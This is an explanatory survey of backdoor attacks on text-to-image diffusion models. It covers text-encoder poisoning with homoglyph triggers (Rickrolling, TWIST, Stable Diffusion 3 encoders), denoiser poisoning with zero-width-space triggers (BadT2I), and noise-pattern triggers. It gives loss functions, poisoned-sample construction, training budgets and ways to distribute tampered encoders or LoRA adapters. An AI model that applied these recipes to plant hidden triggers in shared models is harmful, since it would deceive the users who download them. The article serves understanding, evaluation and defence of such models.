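# Data-poisoning backdoors in text-to-image diffusion models: text-text and text-image trigger pairs

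## How text-to-image models are trained, and what a trigger pair is

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until an image remains, using the prompt to guide each step. The best-known example is Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download, and most research on attacks against such models uses it.

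A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model during training. The model generates what users ask for unless a prompt contains a particular feature, the trigger, in which case it generates what the attacker chose, the target. The attacker trains the model on poisoned samples that link the trigger to the target, and these samples come in two main kinds. A text-text pair links a prompt containing the trigger to another text, and training on it alters the network that encodes prompts. A text-image pair links a caption containing the trigger to a picture, and training on it usually alters the network that generates images. The kind of pair largely determines who can mount the attack and where a defender should look.

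### The parts of the model and one training step

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training the strongest of them often took hundreds of GPU days. Latent diffusion models work on compressed images instead. An image autoencoder has an encoder, ℰ, that shrinks a picture x to a much smaller array of numbers z = ℰ(x), called the latent, and a decoder that turns a latent back into a picture. With a compression factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a 64 by 64 grid, and the compute-heavy part of diffusion runs on that grid.

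The text encoder, τ, splits a prompt y into tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs a vector for each. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned web images to map a picture and its caption to nearby vectors. The denoiser, ε_θ, removes noise from the latent. In Stable Diffusion it is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its input and then expands it again.

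Text reaches the denoiser through cross-attention layers, which compute

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V,

with Q = W_Q · φ(z_t), K = W_K · τ(y) and V = W_V · τ(y). Here φ(z_t) stands for the denoiser's intermediate features of the noisy latent, d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the three W matrices are weights that the denoiser learns. Each position in the image forms a query, each token supplies a key and a value, and the match between query and key determines how much of a token's value flows into that position. An attacker who wants to change what a word does therefore has two places to work: the vectors that τ outputs, or the weights downstream that turn those vectors into image content.

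One training step runs as follows. The program draws a picture x and its caption y from the training set, compresses the picture to z, and picks a random timestep t between 1 and T. It then draws Gaussian noise ε of the same shape as z and mixes the two:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at the first timestep to nearly 0 at the last, so z_t is almost the clean latent when t is small and almost pure noise when t is large. The denoiser receives z_t, t and the caption's vectors τ(y), and predicts the noise that went in. The loss is the squared error of that prediction:

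L = E‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

E is the average over pictures, captions, noise draws and timesteps, and θ is the denoiser's weights. At each training step, an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The formula has no term for whether a caption is true, so if a photograph of a cat has the caption "a dog", the step shifts the weights towards drawing cats for that caption.

Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder and the denoiser together under this loss, but Stable Diffusion uses a pretrained text encoder and autoencoder and trains only the U-Net (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023, *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*). Training also occasionally blanks out the caption so that the finished model can predict noise both with and without a prompt. At generation time, the sampler multiplies the difference between the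 two predictions by a guidance scale, which strengthens the influence of the whole prompt, including any trigger in it.

Later models follow the same outline but use different networks. SD3 and Flux, two of the examples in *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025), replace the U-Net with a transformer that has separate weights for text tokens and image tokens. Imagen and PixArt replace CLIP's text encoder, which accepts at most 77 tokens, with T5-XXL, a language model with 4.7 billion parameters. The early backdoor experiments used CLIP with a U-Net, so their results may not hold for these later models.

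### What counts as a backdoor

*Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) defines the trigger as the input that activates the backdoor and the target as the resulting output. In text-to-image work, the trigger is usually part of the prompt. It can be an odd character, an emoji, a made-up word, an ordinary word, or several words together. Targets vary more than they do in image classification, where the attacker can only choose among class labels. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of these attacks, distinguishes five kinds of target, which are a fixed image, a patch stamped on an otherwise normal picture, an extra object, a swapped object, and an imposed style.

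An adversarial prompt also makes a model produce images it shouldn't, but it works on a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker leaves the weights alone and searches for an input that produces such images. *Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on large models, mentions the nonsense string "Apoploe vesrreaitais", which can produce pictures of birds. The string's vectors already lie close to those of birds in CLIP's space. A backdoor attacker instead acts during training, a distinction that *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) also draws. Because training creates the link between the trigger and its target, the attacker can choose almost any trigger.

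An untouched model may already react to a candidate trigger, and in experiments this reaction can be mistaken for the effect of a backdoor. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) presented the first backdoor attack on the text encoder of an image generator. It built on an earlier finding that a single non-Latin character in a prompt can bias the pictures a clean model produces. A fair test should therefore run the triggered prompts through the clean model as well.

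Poisoning can work without a trigger. Truong and colleagues describe artists who add a faint perturbation to their work so that a model fine-tuned on it produces chaotic images instead of imitating their style. This degrades the model, and anyone who looks at the output can tell that something went wrong. A backdoored model, by contrast, has to respond normally to prompts that don't contain the trigger. Struppek and colleagues treat backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning, which makes a model commit a chosen mistake on chosen inputs, such as labeling one breed of dog as a cat. In a backdoor, the trigger activates the mistake.

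The boundary is less clear when the trigger is a common word. Truong and colleagues give the example of a model that draws Starbucks products whenever a prompt contains "coffee". This behavior fits the definition of a backdoor, but ordinary users would often trigger it without knowing it exists.

### How researchers measure success and damage

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts that yield the target. Lin and colleagues judge each picture with either an image classifier or GPT-4o, a model that can answer questions about images. ASR alone ignores the rest of the prompt. If the trigger should turn a dog into a cat and the prompt asks for a dog in an umbrella, a picture of a cat on a sofa counts as a success even though the umbrella is missing. Lin and colleagues add a "preservation success rate" to catch such losses. Struppek and colleagues doubted that a success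 rate could describe their attack well, since its effects are partly a matter of quality, so they first measured the similarity of the text embeddings of triggered prompts. When the target is one fixed image, the mean squared error (MSE) between the output and that image is enough to measure success.

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is used to measure how much a backdoor damages a model's normal output. An image classifier called Inception converts a batch of generated pictures and a batch of real ones into feature vectors, and FID is the distance between the two sets of vectors, computed from their means and covariances. A lower FID is better, but a downloaded model whose FID matches the advertised figure can still contain a backdoor. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, fine-tuned a generator of celebrity faces with half of its training samples poisoned, and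 its FID on clean inputs was about 10% better than that of the clean model they started from. The extra training probably explains the improvement.

The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits a text. *CLIPScore* (2021) proposed it as a way of grading image captions without human-written references. If c is CLIP's vector for the text and v its vector for the picture, the score is

2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0),

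and it runs from 0 to 2.5, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) sets out. Lin and colleagues use it in two ways. A target CLIP score measures whether the backdoor achieves its target on triggered prompts, and a benign CLIP score measures whether the model still follows clean ones. The copy of CLIP that does the grading should come from a trusted source, since Stable Diffusion's own text encoder is a CLIP encoder and may be the very part that the attacker changed.

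### Text-text pairs and text-image pairs

The names of the pairs come from Ma and colleagues' section on data poisoning. A text-text pair consists of a triggered prompt and its target prompt, and a text-image pair consists of a triggered prompt and a target image. Despite the name, the trigger in a text-image pair is only in the text.

In an example from Zhai and colleagues, whose attack BadT2I trains the denoiser, a trigger written [T] is meant to make the model draw a cat when the prompt asks for a dog. A text-text pair matches the prompt "[T] a dog sits in an umbrella" with the prompt "a cat sits in an umbrella". A text-image pair matches the same triggered prompt with a photograph of a cat in an umbrella.

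To train on the text-text pair, the attacker keeps a clean copy of the text encoder, τ, and adjusts a second copy, τ̃, to reduce the distance

d(τ(target prompt), τ̃(triggered prompt)).

The calculation uses no images, noise or denoiser and changes only the text encoder's weights, so the denoiser's file stays byte-for-byte identical to the clean one. When a user later types the triggered prompt, the denoiser receives vectors that mean "cat" and correctly draws a cat.

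The text-image pair uses the ordinary denoising loss, with the latent z computed from the photograph of the cat and the triggered caption as y. If the text encoder is frozen, the vectors for that caption are fixed, so the optimiser can lower the loss only by changing θ, which includes the cross-attention matrices W_K and W_V. If training also updates the text encoder, as Rombach and colleagues did, the same pair changes both networks. A checksum of the denoiser would therefore not detect a text-text backdoor, and a checksum of the text encoder would not detect most text-image backdoors.

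The losses also take different inputs, which affects how well the label "data poisoning" fits. Ordinary denoiser training uses pictures paired with captions, so a text-text pair that an attacker slipped into a scraped dataset would have no effect. Someone has to train the text encoder separately on such pairs. A text-image pair has the same form as every other sample in the dataset, so it can implant a backdoor during a training run that the attacker doesn't control.

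### Image-image pairs

Another family of attacks does without text and puts the trigger in the starting noise. *TooBad* (2026), a recent member of the family, writes their common form as

x_t = a(t) · x_target + b(t) · ε + c(t) · δ,

where δ is the trigger, an image or pattern, and a, b and c are schedules that vary with the timestep. The first two terms are the usual mixture of picture and noise. Because of the third, the noising process ends in noise with a pattern in it, and the denoiser learns to turn patterned noise into the target while plain noise still gives normal pictures.

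BadDiffusion, an attack by Chou and colleagues, used eyeglasses as the trigger and a picture of a cat as the target in a face generator. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny training images, poisoning 5% of the images was enough for most combinations of trigger and target, while the face generator needed 20%. The number of images these percentages represent depends on the size of the dataset, since 5% of CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images and 5% of CLIP's training data would be 20 million.

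*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) triggers the backdoor by blending a Hello Kitty picture into the noise or placing a small white square on it. Its target is a class of images from the training data, a class from outside it, or one specific picture. On faces, the attack success rate (ASR) reached 96.9% for a class from the training data and stayed above 98% throughout for classes from outside it. *TooBad* instead optimises a trigger pattern that people cannot see.

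Attacks that put the trigger in the noise are less relevant to text-to-image services than their success rates suggest. A user types a prompt, but the software generates the noise, so the attacker must control the sampling step to insert the trigger. Chen and colleagues assume this too, since their victim samples normally and never triggers the backdoor. Ma and colleagues call BadDiffusion the first backdoor attack on text-to-image models, but Chou and colleagues tested it on generators that take no text.

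| Kind of pair | Poisoned sample | Loss | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-text | Triggered prompt and target prompt | Distance between two text embeddings | Text encoder |
| Text-image | Triggered caption and target image | Ordinary denoising loss, sometimes with extra terms | Denoiser; also the text encoder if training updates it |
| Image-image | Triggered noise and target image | Denoising loss with an altered noising process | Denoiser |

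### Two classifications and three attackers

Ma and colleagues divide backdoor attacks on diffusion models into training manipulation and data poisoning. In training manipulation, which includes BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, the attacker intends to release a backdoored model and controls the training and sometimes the sampling. Data poisoning methods, they write, "do not directly interfere with the training process" and only insert poisoned samples. Attacks using text-text and text-image pairs are both data poisoning, and the leading examples are *Rickrolling the Artist* and BadT2I.

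Truong and colleagues sort attacks by whether they enter the model through the denoiser, the conditional model (for text, the text encoder), or a personalisation method, which fine-tunes the model on a few images of one subject. They also record what each attack has to manipulate. Their survey agrees with Ma and colleagues' on BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, which change the training data, the loss and the diffusion process. The surveys disagree on *Rickrolling the Artist* and BadT2I, which Ma and colleagues list as data poisoning but Truong and colleagues record as changing the loss as well as the data. Only some of the attacks that Ma and colleagues list as data poisoning change the data alone, among them BAGM, which ties everyday words to brands.

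On this point Truong and colleagues are right, and the papers themselves bear them out. Struppek and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues both add a loss term that holds the altered network close to the clean one on clean prompts. Lin and colleagues make the structure explicit by writing all these attacks as one weighted sum,

L = α · L_text + β · L_noise + γ · L_utility,

with one term for triggers in the text, one for triggers in the noise and one for normal behaviour. Only a person who runs the training can set γ. Someone who merely contributes samples has to rely on the clean data around them to keep the model normal, and a success rate that researchers obtained with a utility term is weak evidence about what such a person could achieve.

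Sorting attacks by component also has difficulties. Truong and colleagues discuss BadT2I under the conditional model while noting that it fine-tunes the U-Net, and personalisation is a way of training, not a part of the model. One attack, EvilEdit, cannot be described as a pair at all, because it rewrites the cross-attention matrices directly and needs no training data, as *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes. The usual scale of black-box, grey-box and white-box access does not help much either. As Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025) define it in *Responsible Diffusion*, the scale grades how much of the target model an attacker can observe. A backdoor depends instead on the attacker's control over training, and by that measure there are three kinds of attacker.

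A data-only attacker can add samples to a dataset that someone else will train on, but cannot change the loss, the code or the weights. Large datasets scraped from open sources give the attacker a chance to do this. For ordinary training of the denoiser, the poisoned samples must be text-image pairs.

An attacker who trains and releases a model has far more freedom and can use either kind of trigger pair. In what Chou and colleagues call "outsourced training", the attacker may start from a clean public model, add data, change the loss and choose every setting, as long as the result passes the user's quality checks. Zhai and colleagues consider both a dishonest cloud provider and a poisoned base model that victims later fine-tune. In Struppek and colleagues' scenario, the attacker releases only a text encoder, from a web address that resembles the genuine one, and knows nothing about the system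 into which the victim will load it.

The third attacker releases a LoRA adapter, a file of weight changes that users add to a base model to give it a new style or subject. For each weight matrix W it modifies, the adapter supplies two thin matrices whose product is added to W, which keeps the file small. The attacker fully controls the adapter's training, while the victim may have obtained the base model from an honest source. *Trigger without Trace* (2025) describes communities in which millions of users share material for text-to-image models, and notes that VillanDiffusion, the successor to BadDiffusion, had already built its trigger into LoRA.

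## Text-text pairs: backdoors in the text encoder, from 2022

The first backdoors in text-to-image models were text-text ones. In November 2022, Struppek and colleagues altered only the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4. Later researchers call the method Rickrolling, after the paper's title, which refers to the internet prank in which a link unexpectedly leads to a Rick Astley music video. In the main example, a user asks for a boat on a lake and gets pictures of Astley because one "o" in the prompt is Cyrillic instead of Latin.

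Such look-alike characters are called homoglyphs. The Latin o, the Cyrillic o and the Greek omicron look the same on a screen, but a computer stores each under its own code number, so the text encoder receives different input. A person reading the prompt can't see the trigger, and someone typing on a Latin keyboard is very unlikely to produce it by accident. This keeps the backdoor hidden, but the attacker has to get the character into other people's prompts. Struppek and colleagues suggest this could happen through a malicious tool that offers to improve prompts, or through ready-made prompts that people copy from the internet.

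### Training the encoder against a copy of itself

The clean copy of the text encoder, τ, is a frozen teacher. The attacker trains the other copy, the student τ̃, and later distributes it. Each training step uses two separate batches of captions, B and C.

The program inserts the trigger into every caption v in batch B, which gives a triggered caption v⁺. It then compares the student's embedding of v⁺ with the teacher's embedding of the target text y*:

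L_backdoor = (1/|B|) · Σ d(τ(y*), τ̃(v⁺))

The captions w in batch C contain no trigger, and here the student should match the teacher on the same text:

L_utility = (1/|C|) · Σ d(τ(w), τ̃(w))

The distance d is the negative cosine similarity, which is lowest when two embeddings point in the same direction. The total loss is L_utility + β · L_backdoor, where β sets how much the backdoor counts relative to normal behaviour.

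Suppose the target text is "A photo of Rick Astley dancing", one of the targets in the experiments. The student trains on captions about many subjects, each with Cyrillic letters in place of its Latin o's. For each caption, the loss moves the student's output towards the teacher's embedding of the Astley sentence. The captions have little in common except the Cyrillic letter, so the student learns to respond to that letter and ignore the rest. The backdoor can therefore work on a prompt about boats even if no training caption mentions them.

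A user later submits "A boat on a lake" with a Cyrillic o in "boat". The student turns the prompt into vectors close to those the teacher would produce for the Astley sentence. The denoiser receives the prompt only as these vectors, so it draws a man dancing. Struppek and colleagues still found parts of the original prompt in some pictures, and had to replace more than one character to remove them.

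### Replacing the prompt or adding an attribute

The Astley example is what Struppek and colleagues call a target prompt attack, in which a fixed target text replaces the user's prompt. Their target attribute attack keeps the user's scene but changes one aspect of it, such as the style, or adds an item such as a hat or glasses.

Both attacks use the same loss and differ only in the teacher's input. For an attribute attack, the program swaps a single character in the caption, and the teacher receives the same caption with the affected word replaced by the attribute. If the caption is "a harbour at dawn, artwork" and the Cyrillic letter is in "artwork", the teacher might receive "a harbour at dawn, pixel art style". The student learns to encode a word containing this letter as "pixel art style" while preserving the meaning of the words around it. The attack is less reliable on subjects with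 a distinctive look. In one example, some attributes could not be applied to pictures of the actor Steve Carell.

An attribute attack can redefine an ordinary word by using it as the trigger. Struppek and colleagues tied "male" to additional attributes, which biases the pictures without visible loss of quality, and made the names of politicians produce other people. They also used the method for safety, mapping words associated with nudity to an empty string so that they no longer affect the image. This works only for the listed words, so a prompt about taking a shower could still produce nudity because that phrase was not on the list.

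### Training data, success measures and clean prompts

Struppek and colleagues trained on text alone, using captions from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of captioned web images, without the images. A standard run for one target prompt took 100 steps, each with 128 clean captions and 32 triggered ones, or 12,800 clean and 3,200 poisoned texts in total. With 64 triggered captions per step, 100 steps took about 100 seconds on a single V100 graphics card. Using more than 3,200 poisoned texts did not improve results further. Captions from MS-COCO, a standard set of described photographs, worked about equally well, as did Greek, Korean and Armenian look-alikes for the letter o as triggers.

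The table gives averages over five target prompts, with one backdoor per encoder. The first column of figures is the cosine similarity between the student's embedding of a triggered prompt and the teacher's embedding of the target. The second is the similarity between the two encoders' embeddings of the same clean prompt. The last column shows whether the encoder still works with CLIP's image encoder to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset.

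| Encoder | Triggered prompt and target | Clean prompts | FID | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 1.00 | 17.05 | 69.8% |
| Utility term only (β = 0) | 0.26 | 0.99 | 17.68 | 69.1% |
| β = 0.1 (standard) | 0.89 | 0.98 | 17.54 | 69.2% |
| β = 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 16.85 | 69.0% |
| β = 10 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 140.91 | 8.8% |
| Backdoor term only | 0.99 | 0.27 | 155.49 | 2.2% |

The rows for the clean encoder and for β = 0 are controls for the trigger. A Cyrillic o doesn't push a prompt towards these targets unless the backdoor term is in the loss, so the effect at β = 0.1 comes from the training. In the last row, the encoder has learned the backdoor almost perfectly but no longer works as an encoder. It probably gives nearly everything the target's embedding, since nothing in the loss penalizes this. The clean captions are therefore as important to a working backdoor as the poisoned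 ones.

Struppek and colleagues also report a "z-score". They measure how similar the student's embeddings are for pairs of triggered prompts, subtract the average similarity of the same pairs without the trigger, and divide by the variance of the similarities. If the backdoor works, all triggered prompts have nearly the same embedding, so the score is high. It was about 102 for the standard attack and 0.39 for the clean encoder. Because the calculation uses the variance instead of the standard deviation, the score shouldn't be read as a number of standard deviations.

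Checking whether the pictures show the target is a better test than comparing embeddings, which are only an intermediate product. Struppek and colleagues generated pictures from triggered prompts with the altered model, then used an untouched CLIP model to compare them with the target prompt. The average similarity was 30.8 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Pictures that the clean model generated from target prompts scored 30.3, so the trigger worked about as well as typing the target prompt. Pictures made using the encoder trained with the utility term alone scored 15.7.

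Struppek and colleagues put up to 32 backdoors in one encoder, each triggered by a different character. With more target prompt backdoors, the z-score fell and the embeddings of clean prompts moved slightly further from the originals, though FID improved. Even with 32 backdoors, the triggers still produced their targets. Attribute backdoors hardly affected the measurements however many there were, presumably because each one requires a smaller change to the encoder's output.

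Other groups have since repeated the attack and measured its ASR. *TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average ASR of 90% over five targets on Stable Diffusion 1.5. FID worsened by 1.03, about twice the increase in the original paper. *TWIST* lists 635,561 training samples for Rickrolling, roughly forty times the 16,000 texts of a standard run, but this may be the size of the caption file that the program draws from.

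Their results on other models are less consistent. With "dog" as the trigger and a cat as the target, Rickrolling succeeded 79% of the time on SDXL, a later and larger Stable Diffusion model, and 0% on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Settings tuned for a different encoder seem a likelier cause of the 0% than resistance to backdoors in version 2.1's encoder, since Li and colleagues' own encoder attack succeeded 98% of the time on the same model.

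### Why the attack needs no images, and how to undo it

A text-text pair needs no pictures because the text encoder already has an embedding for almost anything a person can describe, and the denoiser can already generate an image from it. The attack can therefore only target something the model could already draw from a written description, and can't teach it a new logo or one particular photograph. Struppek and colleagues point out that a backdoor also fails if its target is a concept that a developer has filtered out of the denoiser's training data.

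The backdoor also works outside image generation. Struppek and colleagues loaded an encoder with 32 backdoors into CLIP Retrieval, a search engine for the billions of web images in LAION-5B. They searched 32 times for "A boat on a lake, oil painting", changing one character each time. The search returned existing images that were close to the 32 target prompts. Any system that uses the encoder therefore inherits the backdoors, even if it doesn't use a diffusion model.

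Since the denoiser is unchanged, a user can remove a Rickrolling backdoor by replacing the text encoder with a clean copy of the original, without knowing the trigger. Harmless edits to the encoder are reversible in the same way. For example, *Minimal, Local, and Robust* (2025) describes a method for reducing bias that changes 768 numbers in the word vectors of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and restoring the original vectors undoes it.

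It is hard for users to know that the encoder needs replacing. People often choose a custom encoder because they prefer its pictures, which they would lose by going back to the original. Li and colleagues found that the most popular text encoder on Civitai, a site for sharing image models and add-ons, had about 115,000 downloads.

Adding other components to a model with a poisoned encoder does not reliably disable the backdoor. Li and colleagues loaded ten LoRA adapters from Civitai, one at a time, into a model with the dog-to-cat backdoor. With the five adapters unrelated to dogs, Rickrolling still succeeded on 70% to 88% of triggered prompts. Of the five dog-themed adapters, three left the success rate at about 80%, one cut it to 4%, and one stopped the backdoor altogether. An adapter that redefines "dog" can evidently interfere with a backdoor on the same word, but a user who doesn't know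 the trigger can't pick an adapter for that purpose.

### Editing one layer instead of training the encoder

The *TWIST* attack reaches the same goal with less computation. Li and colleagues borrowed a technique developed for rewriting facts in language models, which treats certain middle layers as a lookup table where an input pattern retrieves an associated output. The attacker picks one such layer and changes its weights from W to W + uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors. This is called a rank-one update because its effect is confined to a single direction. The edit is meant to change the layer's output a lot when the input resembles the trigger, and very little otherwise.

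The objective still uses a text-text pair. An optimiser searches for an edit that brings the altered encoder's embedding of the trigger, averaged over several sentences, close to a clean teacher's embedding of the target. Li and colleagues protect clean prompts by penalising the size of the edit, whereas Struppek and colleagues train on clean prompts. Li and colleagues call their method data-free. It needs no caption dataset, but the attacker still supplies the trigger, the target and some sentences containing the trigger.

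On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the edit took 25 seconds and changed 2.4 million weights, compared with 123 million for Rickrolling. Its average attack success rate was 91%, and it increased FID by 0.37. The practical difference for ordinary users is small, because the altered weights are still in the text encoder and replacing it with a clean copy removes this backdoor too.

### Models with several text encoders

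Stable Diffusion 3 uses three text encoders: CLIP-L (the encoder in the early models), the larger CLIP-G, and the language model T5-XXL. Each encodes the prompt separately, and the denoiser uses all three outputs. An attacker who replaces only one encoder therefore leaves two that still encode the prompt correctly.

Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Just Enough*, tested how many encoders the attacker has to alter. They applied the Rickrolling losses to each encoder separately, then assembled Stable Diffusion 3 with every combination of clean and poisoned encoders, seven besides the fully clean model. The trigger was again a Cyrillic o. The four kinds of target were a whole prompt, a visual style, a different object in place of a dog, and a different action in place of "pointing".

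| Target | Smallest set that matches poisoning all three | ASR with that set | ASR with all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | CLIP-L, CLIP-G and T5-XXL | 98% | 98% |
| Style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 99.6% | 100% |
| Object | CLIP-G | 100% | 100% |
| Action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 76% |

Attacks on the whole prompt succeeded 70% of the time when both CLIP encoders were poisoned, so the clean T5-XXL was enough to preserve the user's request in nearly a third of cases. Attacks on actions succeeded at most 77% of the time in any version of the experiment. Chen and colleagues suggest that relations between figures depend partly on how the denoiser composes the picture, which an encoder attack doesn't change.

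The position of the trigger may explain some of the differences. The Cyrillic letter is inside the word "dog" in the object attack and inside "pointing" in the action attack. The clean encoders therefore receive a misspelled version of the word the attacker wants to override, and may do little to counteract the change. In the whole-prompt attack, the letter is in one randomly chosen word, and the clean encoders receive all the others intact. Placing the trigger elsewhere in the sentence would be a harder test of whether CLIP-G alone controls objects.

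The result also doesn't carry over directly to other models with several encoders. FLUX has two, and Li and colleagues turned dogs into cats with 95% success by editing only its T5 encoder. FID rose from 29.5 to 32.8, a much larger increase than on the Stable Diffusion models. Which encoder an attacker needs to edit seems to depend on both the target and how the denoiser uses each encoder.

Fully retraining T5-XXL takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues also tried MELT, a variant that trains LoRA adapters on the text encoders. The adapters had between 6.3 and 11.4 million trainable parameters, at most about 0.2% of the encoders' total. ASR was 99% for whole prompts, 99% for objects, 100% for styles and 77% for actions. The differences from full training are too small to mean much, since the whole-prompt and style tests used only 50 captions, but the results show that the size of a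 modern encoder does little to prevent the attack. Checking the main encoder files is also not enough if the user has loaded an adapter that modifies the encoders.

Chen and colleagues also ran full Rickrolling on SDXL, training both of its text encoders. ASR was 90% for a whole prompt, 98% for an object and 100% for a style. The original method can therefore do better on SDXL than Li and colleagues' 79%, though the two groups used different triggers, targets and classifiers.

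### Damage to prompts without the trigger

Struppek and colleagues concluded that their altered encoders are inconspicuous on clean prompts, and the averages in their experiments support this. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) found an exception for prompts close in meaning to the backdoor's target. Chen and Zhu planted an attribute backdoor with black-and-white photography as its target, then prompted the clean and backdoored models with "a black and white photo of a cat", without any trigger. The clean model produced a black-and-white photo, but the backdoored model produced one in colour.

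To explain this, Chen and Zhu look at how far each prompt's embedding has moved. For a prompt x, the drift is

Δ(x) = τ̃(x) − τ(x).

Take a prompt x₀ at the target, such as "a black and white photo of a cat", and a close neighbour such as "a grayscale photo of a cat", which differs from it by a small step δ. The neighbour's drift is then roughly

Δ(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δ(x₀) + J · δ.

J is the Jacobian, a table of slopes that records how quickly each component of the drift changes as the prompt changes in each direction. If the slopes are close to zero, neighbouring prompts move together and keep their relative positions. If the slopes are steep, prompts with almost the same meaning move by quite different amounts, which distorts the encoder's representation of that region.

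Chen and Zhu attribute steep slopes near the target to the two terms of the loss. The backdoor term pulls the embeddings of many unrelated triggered captions towards the target's embedding, while the utility term keeps clean embeddings where they were. The target's embedding barely moves, and the distortion falls on the embeddings of nearby prompts.

They estimated the Jacobian's effect without computing the Jacobian itself. They replaced one descriptor in a prompt with a near-synonym, such as "grayscale" with "monochrome", and divided the resulting change in drift by the distance between the two prompts in the clean encoder. This ratio was generally higher for black-and-white prompts than for neutral ones such as "a studio photo of a cat". The changes in drift also lay mostly along a few directions, whereas random damage would have scattered them. Both results fit the explanation, though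 neither shows that the conflict between the two loss terms is the cause.

For the main comparison, Chen and Zhu combined 20 subjects with 6 descriptions of the target style to get 120 prompts, and matched these with 120 neutral prompts. They measured drift as one minus the cosine similarity between each prompt's clean and backdoored embeddings. Average drift near the target was 9.43 times that of the neutral prompts when the target was black-and-white photography, 3.17 times for blurry photographs and 1.50 times for dogs. Because the neutral prompts hardly moved, even a ratio of nine could correspond to a small change, so the pictures are better evidence of harm.

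Chen and Zhu used a clean CLIP model to score how well each picture matched its prompt, then subtracted the score for the clean model's picture from the score for the backdoored model's. With the black-and-white target, scores for related prompts tended to fall, some by as much as 0.10, which is about a third of a typical score. The differences for neutral prompts stayed near zero. A t-test comparing the two groups gave t = −3.61 and p < 0.001, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. For reference, they also fine-tuned a clean encoder on ordinary captions, but they scored it only on general prompts, so it is unclear how much ordinary fine-tuning alone would lower the scores for black-and-white prompts.

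The dog target showed no such effect (t = 0.21, p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu argue that severe failures remain among the worst-affected dog prompts, but their figures give this little support. At the 5% mark, the loss was 0.026 for dog-related prompts and 0.023 for unrelated ones, and at the 1% mark the unrelated prompts did slightly worse. The evidence for damage to clean prompts is therefore good when the target is a style but weak when it is an object. Chen and Zhu suggest that this difference arises because many prompts share a style direction, while a concept like "dog" occupies a compact region.

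This doesn't contradict the 2022 measurements, which were averages over thousands of MS-COCO captions. Few of those captions ask for a black-and-white photograph. If one in a hundred did, and each of those lost the full 0.10, the average would fall by 0.001. Struppek and colleagues were right that a typical prompt keeps its meaning, but their tests couldn't have revealed damage confined to prompts similar to the target. The clean scores on Stable Diffusion 3 have the same limitation because they also come from MS-COCO captions.

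Chen and Zhu overstate the contrast with the earlier paper. They compare the fall of 0.10 with a drop from about 0.30 to 0.28 that they attribute to Struppek and colleagues. In the original paper, however, the 0.30 is a baseline for how well pictures match the target prompt, which measures attack success, not clean behaviour. The Rickrolling encoders in Chen and Zhu's comparison also all carry attribute backdoors. Struppek and colleagues say target prompt backdoors disturb the encoder more, so their effect on nearby prompts could be larger.

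The drift seems to come from retraining the encoder's weights. Chen and Zhu found almost none with Textual Inversion, a personalisation method that learns a vector for one new word and freezes everything else. They argue that a defence that only neutralises the trigger would leave the drift, because it doesn't restore the embeddings of other prompts. They infer this from how such defences work and didn't measure a repaired encoder. Replacing the text encoder with a clean copy would remove both the trigger and the drift.

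## Text-image pairs: backdoors in the image generator, from 2023

Replacing the text encoder with a clean copy doesn't remove a backdoor in the denoiser. In May 2023, Zhai and colleagues published BadT2I, an attack that freezes the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4 and fine-tunes only the denoiser, a U-Net.

The standard trigger in BadT2I is a zero-width space, a character that is invisible on screen but still reaches the text encoder. It carries almost no meaning, so a clean model should largely ignore it.

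### How BadT2I builds its poisoned samples

BadT2I has three versions, which Zhai and colleagues call the pixel, object and style backdoors. The pixel backdoor stamps a small picture on an otherwise normal image. To build a poisoned sample, the attacker takes a captioned image from LAION-Aesthetics, covers its upper left corner with a patch of 128 by 128 pixels, and adds the trigger [T] to the caption y. The loss is the ordinary denoising loss:

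L_pixel = E‖ε_θ(z_t^patch, t, τ([T] y)) − ε‖²

Here z_t^patch is the noisy latent of the patched image. The U-Net learns that images with this caption have a patch in the corner.

The object backdoor makes the model generate a cat when a prompt for a dog includes the trigger, [T]. The attacker takes a photograph of a cat with a caption such as "a cat asleep on a sofa" and changes the caption to "[T] a dog asleep on a sofa". The attacker doesn't have to edit any images, and the rest of the caption still fits the photograph.

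Training then uses a frozen copy of the original U-Net, ε̂, as a teacher. Each step adds noise to the cat photograph and gives the result to both networks. The teacher receives the original caption, the U-Net in training receives the altered one, and the loss is the difference between their predictions:

L_object = E‖ε_θ(z_t^cat, t, τ([T] y_dog)) − ε̂(z_t^cat, t, τ(y_cat))‖²

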